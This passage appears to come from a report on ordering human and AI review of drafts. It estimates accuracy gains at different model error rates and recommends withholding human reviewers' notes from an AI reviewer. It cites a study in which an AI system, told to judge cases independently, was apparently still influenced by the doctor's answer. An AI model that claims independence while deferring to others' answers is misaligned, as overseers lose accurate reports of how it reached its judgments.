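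The best order therefore depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose Yan's figures applied to an item that the model gets wrong in 5% of drafts. Answering first would raise overall accuracy by 0.05 × 16.2, or 0.8 percentage points, but the small loss on correct advice, if real, would lower it by about as much (0.95 × 1.0). If the model got 20% of severity grades wrong, the net gain would be about 2.4 points. The office could therefore ask for a first opinion on grades and recommendations in complex cases and skip it for routine facts.

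An AI reviewer needs the same protection from other people's answers. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway. The office should give an AI reviewer the draft and the case file, but not the human reviewer's notes.
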